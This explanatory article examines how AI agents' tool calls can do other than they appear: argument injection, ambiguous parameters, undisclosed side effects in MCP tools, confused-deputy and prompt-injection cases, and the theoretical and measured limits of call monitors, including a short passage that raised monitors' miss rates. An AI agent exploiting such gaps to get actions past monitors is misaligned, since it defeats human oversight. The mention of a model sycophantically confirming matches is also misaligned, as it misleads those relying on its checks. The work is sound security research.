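# When a tool call does something other than it appears to do: argument injection, ambiguous parameters and hidden side effects in AI agents

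## What a tool call is and where its meaning can change

A tool call is a structured request from a language model, made of a tool name and arguments, that other software carries out. A model on its own produces only text, but through tool calls it can search a disk, send an email or refund a payment. An AI agent is a model that makes such calls in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next step. The harness is the program around the model that receives its tool calls, checks them and passes them on for execution.

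People, other models and automatic monitors all judge tool calls, ideally before the calls run. They judge the text of the call, which includes a name, some arguments and perhaps a description. The call's effect is any change or data flow that running it causes. That effect depends on code that most of these judges never read, and on the state of a disk or remote service, which they don't know. The text and the effect usually match. When they don't, someone can approve one thing while the computer does another, and an attacker can look for those cases.

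### The path of one call

Suppose a user asks an agent to find an invoice in the Documents folder, and the agent has a tool, search_files, with two parameters, name and folder. The model's only information about the tool is its description, which consists of the tool's name, an input schema that lists the parameters and their types, and some text on what the tool does. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, explains that these descriptions go into the system message, the standing instructions at the top of the model's input. The guide suggests checking whether an intern could use the function correctly given only its description.

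The model responds with something like this:

```
{"name": "search_files",
 "arguments": {"name": "invoice", "folder": "Documents"}}
```

At this point the search has not run. The application has to run the function and send the result back to the model, which then either answers the user or makes another call.

The tool's code often belongs to somebody else. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which servers offer tools to AI agents. The harness requests a server's list of tools, passes the descriptions to the model, and later sends the server the chosen tool's name and arguments (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count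 of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories. The user and the agent's builder may well not know who wrote search_files.

Many components can interpret a tool call between the model and the disk. Their order varies between harnesses, and many harnesses leave some out.

| Reader | What it has to go on | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Conversation, tool description, earlier results | The tool's code |
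| Schema validator | Arguments and their declared types | The user's purpose, and what the values refer to |
| Fixed rules | Tool name, sometimes arguments | Cases the rules' author did not foresee |
| Call monitor | Tool name and arguments, usually part of the conversation | The tool's code, the present state of the disk |
| Person at an approval prompt | Whatever the dialog displays | Usually the same things as the monitor |
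| Tool code | Arguments, its own settings and credentials | The user's reasons for asking |
| Operating system or remote service | The concrete operation and the credential behind it | The task and the conversation |

The fixed rules often include an allowlist, which is a list of commands or tools that may run without a person's approval. A call monitor is a rule set, classifier or model that checks a call before it runs. An approval prompt is a dialog where a person decides whether to allow the call.

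Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has all three. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, it first applies its rules for denying a call or asking the user, and a classifier then judges the remaining calls. The classifier starts with a quick yes or no and reasons at length only about the calls it flags. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because Anthropic's engineers strip out the model's own messages and the tools' outputs. In the invoice case, it would find a request for an invoice and a search for an invoice, and let the call through. This classifier is now the main check for many users. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that it has replaced routine approval prompts by default on several plans, and that manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

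A person reviewing a tool call would not necessarily know more about what it will do. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call and that the harness display the tool's inputs before sending them. Those inputs are the call's arguments, so the reviewer sees the same text the harness already has.

Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put a checkpoint along this path. They find that a checkpoint near the model has plenty of context about the task but little power to enforce anything, while one near the resource has the power but hardly any context. They describe a wrapper that checks a tool's arguments as "blind to hidden side effects", a side effect being any effect beyond the result the caller asked for. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a running call can reach, is close to the resource. It can keep search_files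 from writing to the rest of the disk regardless of the tool's description, but it cannot determine whether the user wanted to send a permitted email. They advise using several checkpoints together, which seems right because the request and the effect are not both visible at any point listed in the table.

### Four mismatches

Suppose the user wants to find a file called "-old". The tool's code may pass that name to a separate command-line program, and such programs commonly treat a word that starts with a hyphen as an option, a setting that changes how they work. The program then either stops with an error because it doesn't recognize the option, or recognizes it and searches in a different way. This is an example of argument injection, in which the receiving program treats a value meant as data as an option or instruction. Far more harmful versions have appeared in commercial agents.

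*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes this mix-up as a recurring problem in security. In SQL injection, for example, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Engineers can fix SQL injection properly by using queries that keep the value separate from the command, so the database never interprets the value as part of the command.

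Argument injection is easily confused with prompt injection, in which text the model reads steers it against its user's wishes. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. Prompt injection changes which call the model makes, whereas argument injection changes what a call does once the model has made it. A call unwanted by the user may therefore look odd in the first case but ordinary in the second.

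A parameter can also have two reasonable readings, with no commands involved. Glama, a public directory of MCP servers, has pages for two tools from different servers that are both named *search_files* and both have a text field called "pattern". The first tool, whose code is reproduced on its page, treats the field as a glob, a notation in which an asterisk stands for any run of characters. The second matches any part of a file name and ignores capitals. Neither developer made a mistake, but the same search can give different results. According to the tools' instructions, a search for "invoice" with the second tool finds Invoice_March.pdf in any subfolder, while the first finds only an item called exactly "invoice". An agent used to the second tool could therefore search with the first and wrongly tell its user that there is no invoice.

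A tool can also have effects that its description omits. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a file search tool described as "Search local files by name." In one variant, the code also uploads the user's query to a remote server. In others, it loosens the permissions on the folder before searching, or searches cloud storage as well. The search works in every case, so users can't detect these effects from a correct-looking result.

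Shi and colleagues call this a description-code inconsistency, and they define it with four sets: the functions a description claims and the functions the code has, the effects the description discloses and the effects the code causes. A tool is inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim,

where Φ stands for functions and Ψ for effects. The two halves are not alike. Functions have to match in both directions, so a tool that claims a cloud search it never performs counts as inconsistent. Effects only have to fall within what the description disclosed, so a warning about an upload that never happens does no harm under the definition. By this measure the researchers found inconsistencies in about a tenth of the tools they examined.

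An MCP server can declare such things in annotations on a tool, for example that it only reads and never modifies. But these are hints, and the protocol requires the harness to distrust them unless it trusts the server. In a blog post, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) point out that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. They recommend sandboxes and network controls for anyone who needs a guarantee.

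The last mismatch arises from changes between judging a call and executing it, a period called the check-use gap. Suppose the folder argument is "Current", a shortcut to this month's documents. A person approves the search just before midnight on the last day of the month, a scheduled job then repoints the shortcut, and the search runs in a folder the person never had in mind, although the text of the call is the same. Tools and stored data can change too. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change over time, and a server that keeps a shopping cart may give the model an identifier for it and look up what the identifier refers to again on every call. Permission can also lapse when nothing else has changed. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call may be fine as the first step of a task but no longer fine as the fiftieth.

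None of these variants requires malicious intent. Shi and colleagues trace many inconsistencies to stale documentation and to features that drift from their original purpose. Their opening example is a weather tool that also saves the user's queries and reports them to an analytics service, probably with no ill intent. Sensible engineering can also create hidden side effects. OpenAI's guide advises developers to merge functions that always run one after the other, so a function that looks up a location might also mark it. This saves the model a step, but it turns a tool that only read data into one that also writes it, and the write is hidden if nobody updates the description.

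An attacker can exploit any of these openings deliberately, by choosing a file name, publishing a server or moving a shortcut at the right moment. The text of the call can be the same whether the cause is malice or carelessness, so someone reading the calls can't tell which it was. But an attacker can make a rare failure much more likely. If one file name in a million makes a search program do the wrong thing, ordinary users will hardly ever notice, but an attacker who can choose the name will choose that one.

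### Why a valid call can be the wrong call

Checking calls against the schema catches none of the four variants. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's calls conform to the declared schema, and recommends leaving it on. For search_files, strict mode ensures that the call has two pieces of text in the right fields and nothing extra. All four variants satisfy this, because "-old" is text, "invoice" is text under either reading, the hidden upload isn't in the call, and "Current" is the same word before and after midnight.

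*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the effect of requiring models' calls to fit a schema on BFCL, a benchmark that compares each call with the expected function and arguments. The Llama and Mistral models already wrote well-formed calls every time, and the schema changed their share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the schema raised the share of well-formed calls by 15.5 percentage points and the share of correct calls by 5.5. The smaller gain is consistent with the schema fixing the format of calls that already had the right function and arguments.

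*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tests how much a wrong argument matters when its type is right. Each task was run twice on simulated tools. In one of the two runs, after the model had written its first call and before the tool ran, the harness replaced an argument with a wrong value that the schema accepts, such as Manchester for London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs and seven models, the share of wrong final answers was 52.4% without the swap and 74.5% with it.

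These models, including GPT-4o-mini, are old by now, and the harness never gave them the parameter schemas, which helps explain the poor starting point. The levels are therefore a poor guide to current agents. The paired comparison is more solid, and so is the difference between two ways of scoring the runs. Gurram's figures, including the 22-point increase, come from a program that checks each run against what the tools should have returned. A panel of three language models, which compared the final answers with short task descriptions and had no correct values to check against, put the increase at 2.5 points.

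A tool call can be well formed without being authorized. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, gives the example of a tool that changes where a merchant's payouts go. A schema can reject a malformed account number, but it can't check whether a well-formed one belongs to someone who should get the money. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three agent-building toolkits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent may call, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses when in doubt.

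The proposed remedy is a list of permitted values that the operator writes and the model cannot influence. This looks sound for account numbers. For search_files, the operator could list permitted folders, which would prevent many problems. But the list would not determine how the tool interprets "invoice" or reveal the upload, because this kind of check only compares arguments with permitted values and does not examine what happens inside the tool.

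### The confused deputy

Programmers ran into this problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler, the program that translates source code, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

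The argument in this story was a valid file name. Hardy insists that the code that wrote to the user's chosen file was also correct until somebody gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user's and its own, and no way to specify which one to use. Hardy never says whether the user intended any harm, but the records would have been lost either way.

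On their own, the four mismatches explain only why a call might do something unexpected. A search tool that misreads a file name is a nuisance, but it becomes dangerous when it can access things that whoever supplied the name cannot.

Tymshare's engineers could not just have the compiler check for forbidden names, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write there. They added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but soon met programs that needed more than two. Hardy's answer was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file but can't give it one for the billing records, because the user doesn't have one. In such a system, search_files would receive the folder itself rather than the word "Documents" or "Current", so a shortcut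 that moved afterwards would make no difference. The hidden upload would need a capability for the network, which nobody has a reason to give to a file search.

An agent can also be a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the attack using R, the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when an action touches a resource s such that (user, s) ∉ R but (agent, s) ∈ R. For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access for everyone's salary, and the agent provides the salaries.

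Surapani and colleagues describe a case that this formula doesn't quite fit. A user asks an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent, which handles finance, but doesn't mention that the job was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The user may have every right to make payments, but whoever wrote the email does not, and that person never appears in the system as a user. Among the differences from the operating-system case, Surapani and colleagues list that the hostile request arrives as content, in a document or a message, rather than as an explicit call. Authority is also spread over more parties, and the decisions are made by a model whose output varies with its prompt.

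David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for a related reason. A model only predicts the next token and doesn't separate data from instructions, so the fix that worked for databases can't be applied. On this view, developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only limit the harm a confused language model does. David C therefore favors limits that don't depend on the model's judgment, and endorses the rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Hardy's capabilities would be one way to build such limits, but Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no agent framework that applies capabilities from end to end.

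## What can be known about a call before it runs

Many coding agents have a tool that takes one argument, a script, and runs it in a shell, the program that carries out typed commands. A call monitor can read the whole script before it runs, but no program can work out for every script whether it will write a file outside, say, the Documents folder.

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what can be known about a call before it runs. For any property of behavior that some programs have and others lack, no program can tell correctly in every case whether a given program has it.

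For the folder question the proof is short. Suppose somebody has written a checker that always answers correctly. Take any program P and put it into this script:

```
run P, and discard anything it tries to write
create an empty file on the Desktop
```

The second line runs only if P finishes, so the script writes outside Documents exactly when P stops. A checker that could tell whether the script writes outside Documents could therefore also tell whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every P, so the checker can't exist.

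The proof covers language models as well as rule sets because it makes no assumption about how the checker works. But it assumes a computer with unlimited time and memory. The theorem does not apply to a harness that stops every script after a minute, since a checker could in principle run the script for a minute on an exact copy of the machine and watch what happens. If the script contacts a remote service, the checker needs a copy of that service too.

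### What a checker can still do

Rice's theorem shows that no checker can correctly answer a nontrivial question about behavior for every program. A designer can still build a checker that handles only some programs, or one that sometimes fails to give the right answer.

Keeping arbitrary programs out of tool calls requires restricting what a call can express. The search_files tool takes two text fields and runs fixed code, so a call to it can't contain an arbitrary program, and someone who has read the code may be able to list everything a call can do. The restriction also has to hold wherever the code passes those fields. If the code pastes one of them into a shell command, the caller may again be able to run arbitrary programs.

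A checker that gives up always being right has to approximate. One checker might allow only scripts made of a few known commands with every path written out in full. If its list is sound, it never lets through a write outside the folder, but it also blocks a harmless script that builds a file name from today's date. Another might block only scripts that match a known bad pattern, which allows the date script but also any bad script with a new pattern. The choice between these two kinds of error remains when a checker watches a program run. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a command which reads one file and then writes another has moved data between them, because system calls don't generally reveal the exact flow.

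*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes proof-carrying code, where whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the policy. The supplier has the hard task of finding the proof. The checker only has to verify it, which is mechanical. This too errs towards blocking, because the checker rejects a harmless program if its supplier can't find a proof.

### One text, two readings

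All of these checkers need to read a script the way the shell will read it, and that is harder than it sounds. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, give a harmless example. A folder contains three files named a, b and c, and the variable x holds the text "a b". Then:

```
ls $x       lists the two files a and b
ls "$x"     looks for one file named "a b" and reports an error
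```

A checker that ignored the quotation marks would be wrong about one of these commands. Before running ls, the shell rewrites the words that follow it in four stages. First it fills in variables, home folders, arithmetic and the output of nested commands. Then it splits the result at the spaces, replaces patterns such as a* with the names of matching files, and removes the quotation marks. The pattern stage depends on which files are on the disk, so the same text can produce different arguments at different times. Professionals get this wrong too. Greenberg and Blatt mention a script from the games platform Steam that wiped users' hard drives because its author had misunderstood the rewriting.

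A more careful checker would avoid the mistake with the quotation marks, but two careful parsers can still interpret a command differently without either being wrong, because POSIX, the standard these shells aim to follow, leaves some behavior open. Greenberg and Blatt count 70 relevant uses of the word "unspecified" and 17 of "undefined". POSIX permits two outcomes in one of their examples, where a loop calls a function that contains the command break, meaning "leave the loop", followed by a command to print "hi". Most shells don't let a function break out of its caller's loop, so they print "hi". Zsh, and the old version of bash that came with Apple's computers, leave the loop and print nothing.

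Shells also depart from the standard where it is clear. On 418 conformance tests, bash failed 4, dash 20, yash 22, ksh 23 and mksh 35. These versions came from a Linux release that is now old, so the counts will have changed. Greenberg and Blatt's own shell, Smoosh, failed none, but it still wouldn't be the right basis for a call monitor. A monitor has to predict what the shell that runs the script will do, bugs included, and that may differ from what the standard requires.

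The better remedy is for the harness to start the program directly and pass it a list of arguments, with no shell in between to split or rewrite them. Spaces and quotation marks then have only one reading. The program may still treat a file name such as "-old" as an option.

Security engineers met the same difficulty on networks. The intrusion detection systems of the 1990s read copies of passing packets and looked for signs of an attack. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, point out that a packet matters less than what the receiving machine does with it, and that the detection system can't even reliably predict whether the receiver will accept it. They tested four of the most popular commercial products, and all four were vulnerable to every kind of attack the paper describes. Those products only listened, so traffic kept flowing when they failed. Call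 monitors have one advantage over them, because a harness can refuse to run any call that its monitor hasn't approved.

Moving the check closer to the effect helps, up to a point. Some tools intercept system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. By then the shell has finished rewriting the command. Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, reports what went wrong over several versions of such a tool. It had to reproduce the operating system's rules for interpreting a request, and didn't always do so correctly. It overlooked indirect routes to a resource, and what it had checked could change before being used. Denying a system call also had side effects.

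### The reference monitor

Garfinkel's troubles are failures to meet a standard that was already three decades old. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel how to protect the machine against a malicious user who could run programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, sets out the panel's answer, the reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

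- nobody can tamper with it;
- it checks every access, without exception;
- it is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Anderson applies these to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended the check while most of the operating system was running, so it didn't check every access. If the operating system is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. The panel also had little faith in proving a system secure by hiring teams to attack it, because a failed attack doesn't show that the system has no flaws. Every known team had so far succeeded.

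A language model that reads tool calls falls well short of this standard. Nobody can test such a model completely. A harness can send it every tool call, but not every file write and network request that the tool's code then makes. Text written by an attacker may also sway the model's judgment, which is a kind of tampering. Anthropic's engineers reduce that risk by removing tool outputs from what Claude Code's classifier reads. A sandbox fits Anderson's description better because it operates where the accesses happen, if it is simple enough to trust.

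### What watching can enforce

Schneider asks which policies a monitor that meets all three requirements could enforce if it watches a program step by step and stops it just before a violation. The monitor can base its decision on the steps so far and the step about to happen, but not on what the program would do later or what it would have done with other inputs.

Write P̂(σ) when a policy accepts σ, a sequence of steps. Schneider shows that the policy must judge each run separately and must satisfy two conditions:

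¬P̂(τ) ⇒ ¬P̂(τσ) for every continuation σ, and

¬P̂(σ) ⇒ ¬P̂(σ[..i]) for some i,

where τ is a finite run and σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ. In words, no later step can redeem a run that has gone bad, and every bad run goes bad at some definite step. Policies of this kind are safety properties. They state that some bad thing never happens.

"Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it with a single bit of memory that records whether the program has read a file yet. "Nobody waits forever for the printer" is not a safety property, because however long someone has waited, their turn may still come. "The messages reveal nothing about the file" is not one either, because whether a message reveals anything depends on what the program would have sent had the file been different, and a monitor observes only one run. The monitor can instead enforce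 the stricter rule against sending anything after a read, but this would also block an email that has nothing to do with the file.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. For example, it can't guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds, because time keeps passing even if it stops the program.

Schneider also warns that the rule about messages works only if the monitor recognizes every way to send one, and some may lie "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For example, if search_files quietly uploads each query, it is a way to send a message. A monitor that counts only calls to send_email would apply its rule correctly but miss the upload.

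*Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can do more than stop a program. Some can also suppress steps, some can also insert them, and an edit automaton can do both. Suppose a market requires anyone who takes apples to pay for them. If a customer takes apples before paying, a monitor that can only stop the program has no good choice, because payment may or may not follow. An edit automaton can hold back the taking until the payment arrives, then let both through. By holding back every step until the run so far is acceptable, it can enforce any property of finite runs.

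That result depends on the monitor being able to delay steps. If it must pass on each acceptable step as it comes, and any sequence of steps is possible, it can enforce only safety properties, even if it can insert and suppress steps. A monitor often cannot delay an agent's calls, because the agent chooses its next call after reading the result of the last one. The monitor could hold outgoing emails until the end of a task, but if it held back a search, the agent would have no results to use in choosing its next call.

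### A theory for agents that call tools

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) reworks this theory for AI agents. Its running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three policies. The assistant may not email personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list, may not transfer more than a fixed sum to any recipient in a day, and may not send anything more once the user revokes its access.

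Ray identifies four ways in which such an assistant differs from the classical picture. Deciding whether an email contains personal information requires a judgment that may be wrong. Effects can be irreversible, such as when money has been sent. Names and amounts can take endlessly many values, so the monitor can't work from a finite list of possible calls. Text from strangers can influence what the assistant proposes. Each theorem in the paper deals with one or two of these differences, under assumptions that exclude the others.

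The first case assumes that the monitor always gets correct answers to the questions in its policy. It must prevent every violation and never interfere with a run that obeys the policy. Ray proves that a monitor which has to decide on each call before it runs can enforce exactly the safety properties whose acceptable histories its memory can recognize, leaving aside policies that no run satisfies. The daily limit and the revocation rule meet this condition. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not, although an edit automaton could enforce it by holding the payment. Ray's monitor has to decide immediately. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop a run that would have obeyed the policy. Letting the monitor replace the call or decide at random doesn't enlarge the set of policies it can enforce.

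The halting problem also limits what can be checked about the rules themselves, such as whether a set of rules can ever block anything. Ray shows that this is undecidable if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. It becomes decidable in a narrower language, where counters only go up, each belongs to one recipient or to the whole system, and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Once a counter has passed the largest number in the rules, its exact value no longer matters, and an analysis can follow one recipient in place of all of them. The restriction loses little here, because the narrower language still covers spending limits and revocation.

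### The price of imperfect judgment

Whether an email contains personal information is a different kind of question, and the monitor will sometimes get it wrong. Two numbers describe its errors on such questions: recall, the share of harmful cases that it catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it wrongly blocks. Let I be everything the monitor can see before a call runs, and let β be the share of harmful calls it may miss, so that recall is at least 1 − β. Write roc_I(β) for the lowest false-positive rate that any rule using I can reach. By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule blocks the calls whose visible features are most typical of harmful calls relative to harmless ones. Ray concludes that no ensemble or wrapper using the same information can do better. Richer information I′ can only help:

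roc_I′(β) ≤ roc_I(β).

The theorem assumes a single decision and a fixed mix of calls that doesn't react to the monitor.

Suppose one search tool is honest and another uploads queries as a hidden side effect, but their calls, descriptions and surrounding conversations are identical. Then the monitor's information, I, does not help it detect harm, and roc_I(β) = 1 − β. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful searches must also block 90% of the harmless ones. A more capable model would do no better with the same text, but even a modest one might if it could read the tool's code.

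In a similar case from Ray's experiments, the calls in each of 123 pairs had identical text and differed only in whether the instruction behind them came from the user or from a tool's output. Any monitor given only the call would score 0.5, which is chance. When three small models were also told where the instruction came from, the largest, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.967, but the smallest could not use the extra information and stayed at 0.5.

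Errors also add up over a task. If all H steps of a run are violations and the monitor misses each independently with probability β, at least one gets through with probability 1 − (1 − β)^H. With β at 5% and 20 steps, that probability is 64%. To reduce it to 5%, the monitor could miss only about one violation in 400.

Real agents also react when a monitor blocks them, as Garfinkel's programs did when the tool denied a system call. Ray illustrates the problem this creates for evaluation with two imaginary agents that take two steps each. The monitor's scores are uninformative, and each agent's first call may be harmful. Without a monitor, both agents always make a harmless second call. After a block, one still does, but the other may try something harmful. A monitor that must take no risks has to block the first call in both cases. For the second agent it also has to block the next call, which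 will sometimes have been harmless. Logs from unmonitored runs look the same for both agents, so in general they can't show how many harmless calls a monitor will block once it is switched on. Ray gives a method for computing the best trade-off, but it requires a complete finite model of how the agent responds to blocks, which nobody has for a real agent.

For developers who still want a guarantee, Ray adapts conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets the monitor's threshold using a sample of known violations. In a run of at most H steps, if the expected miss rate at each step is at most δ/H, the chance of an unsafe run is at most δ, on average over such samples. The guarantee doesn't require knowing how the monitor works inside, but it does require that violations in use resemble those in the sample, and an attacker has reason to make them different. If changes to the text the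 monitor reads can raise its miss rate by up to η per step, the bound grows to δ + Hη. A stricter threshold can compensate, but only if someone has verified that η is below δ/H. In Ray's test, adding one fixed 16-token passage to that text raised the miss rate of 8 out of 11 models by an estimated 20 to 60 percentage points. Ray measured this at only one threshold, so the result doesn't show whether a stricter one could compensate.

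The guarantee can require blocking most or even all ordinary tasks. Ray calibrated 23 models on short instructions, 97 of them ordinary tasks and 35 the goals of attacks. With a target of missing at most 5% of attacks, every model had to block everything. The small sample is enough to explain this result. Each calibration used about half of the 35 attacks, and the method adds one miss as a precaution, which already exceeds 5% of so few attacks, so even a perfect monitor would have had to block everything. At the more informative 10% target, one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the attacks and blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks.

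Ray also ran a small agent 949 times under each of three conditions. Without a monitor, attacks succeeded in 4.7% of runs and the agent completed 25.4% of its tasks. A strict monitor cut successful attacks to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls, and completed tasks fell to 18.0%. A milder monitor blocked 12% of calls, and the agent still completed 24.3% of its tasks. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of those runs, but the drop from 4.7% could be due to chance. The models are weak by current standards, so these results are little guide to how much a good monitor would hinder an agent today. The trade-off will remain wherever a monitor can't tell some harmful calls from harmless ones.

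Theory can't establish how often agents make calls that a checker can't settle in advance. An impossibility proof needs only one script that defeats the checker, and Turing's argument would hold even if no agent ever wrote such a script. Perhaps most scripts that agents write are short lists of familiar commands that a cautious checker could settle correctly, and most search tools only search. But an attacker will look for the exceptions, so a low rate in ordinary use wouldn't be much comfort by itself. Finding out how many exceptions there are, and how easily an attacker can find one, requires studying the tools and agents that people actually use.

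## How often tools do something other than they say

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every tool, but a checker that is right about most tools can still show how common misleading descriptions are. Most of the evidence concerns MCP tools, because thousands of MCP servers have public code. Shi and colleagues give the most detailed count, which includes both tools whose function doesn't match their description and tools with effects the description leaves out.

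### Seven kinds of inconsistency

Shi and colleagues distinguish seven kinds and illustrate each with a variant of their file search tool. As before, Φ stands for functions.

| Kind | Description | What the code does | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage | Φ_claim ⊂ Φ_act |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only | Φ_act ⊂ Φ_claim |
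| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file | Φ_claim ∩ Φ_act = ∅ |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches by name | No single Φ_claim fits the text |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk, then searches | An undisclosed effect costs more than a threshold τ |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Lets every user of the machine change the folder, then searches | An undisclosed effect changes something lasting |
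| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Searches, and uploads the query | An undisclosed effect sends sensitive data outside |

The last three kinds are undeclared side effects. The kinds can overlap. For instance, searching cloud storage sends the query to a remote server, so the undeclared function in the top row also involves an undeclared data flow. The threshold τ has no fixed value. The instructions for the model that judges the tools mention only "excessive" consumption, so the model has to decide what that means.

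### How DCIChecker works

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to find these inconsistencies by reading a tool's source code without running it. It first looks for the places where a server registers its tools, which Python developers do in four common ways. From each place, it takes the tool's description and finds the function that a call to the tool would run.

That function might pass the search term to a helper in another file, and the upload could be in the helper. DCIChecker therefore follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep, and collects their code together. It also lists any sensitive operations it recognizes, such as network requests, file deletions and reads of environment variables, which often hold passwords.

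Three levels are enough for most tools. Of the 9,975 tools the researchers measured, about 85% needed no more than two levels. At the third level, fewer than 5% of the remaining calls led to more of the project's own code, but 43% led to external libraries, which DCIChecker doesn't open. If a library function uploads data and its name isn't on the list of sensitive operations, the bundle won't show the upload.

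DCIChecker then prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to compare the description with the bundle twice, once to identify descriptions that match their code and once to identify those that don't. Both prompts list the seven kinds of inconsistency, and the model gives a label and its reasons each time. If the two labels agree, DCIChecker accepts the result. If they differ, even if only about the kind, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to give the model both sets of reasons and have it decide.

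To test this procedure, the researchers selected 400 real tools, 200 that DCIChecker had classified as consistent and 200 as inconsistent. Two of them checked every tool by hand, and a third settled disagreements. They found 197 inconsistent tools and 203 consistent ones. In the table, recall is the share of inconsistent tools that were flagged, and precision is the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent.

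| Method | Inconsistent tools found (of 197) | Consistent tools flagged (of 203) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether they match | 93 | 4 | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Ask whether they differ | 197 | 53 | 78.8% | 100% |
| Ask both, then arbitrate | 192 | 8 | 96.0% | 97.5% |

When the model only had to say whether description and code matched, it missed more than half of the inconsistencies. Shi and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with what a question suggests. A model trying to confirm a match accepts the description unless the mismatch is obvious, and real mismatches seem to be subtle. On a separate set of 560 pairs, half of which contained mismatches written by a model and selected by a person, the model found 92% of the mismatches when asked the same question.

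Sycophancy may not be the whole explanation, because the two prompts differ in more than direction. The matching prompt tells the model to focus on whether the functions align, while the other tells it to look for any evidence that the code goes beyond the description. A search tool that works properly but also uploads the query could pass the matching test without any sycophancy. Either way, anyone using a model to vet tools would do better to have it look for problems, and then sort out the false alarms.

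Even with arbitration, DCIChecker found only 26 of the 40 vague descriptions in the artificial set, compared with at least 38 of 40 for every other kind of case.

Existing security scanners found far fewer inconsistencies. Of the 197 inconsistent real tools, Agent Scan flagged 50, Bandit 34, MCP-Shield 21 and Semgrep 5. These programs look for attacks or risky code, and a tool can have a false description without containing either.

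### How many tools are inconsistent

Shi and colleagues took their tools from an existing collection. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) had gathered 17,630 entries from six online marketplaces for *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, and kept 8,060 servers after discarding placeholders, abandoned copies and other invalid entries. Shi and colleagues used only the servers written in Python, nearly 40% of the working ones, and extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 of them.

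Of these tools, 2,170 had no description. One likely reason is that MCP's Python toolkit can take the description from a comment in the code, and some developers never write the comment. DCIChecker audited the other 17,030 tools and flagged 1,907 as inconsistent, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of those audited. It found at least one inconsistent tool on 775 servers (35%).

The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the 97.5% recall applies only to the test sample. DCIChecker had flagged half of the tools in that sample, but it flagged only about one in nine in the full audit. Among the 200 sampled tools that it had passed, the researchers found 5 inconsistent ones. If that 2.5% rate held for all 15,123 tools that it passed, it missed about 380 inconsistent tools and correctly found about 1,830. Its recall would then be about 83%, and about 13% of the audited tools would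 be inconsistent. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate and are compatible with a recall anywhere from about 68% to 94%.

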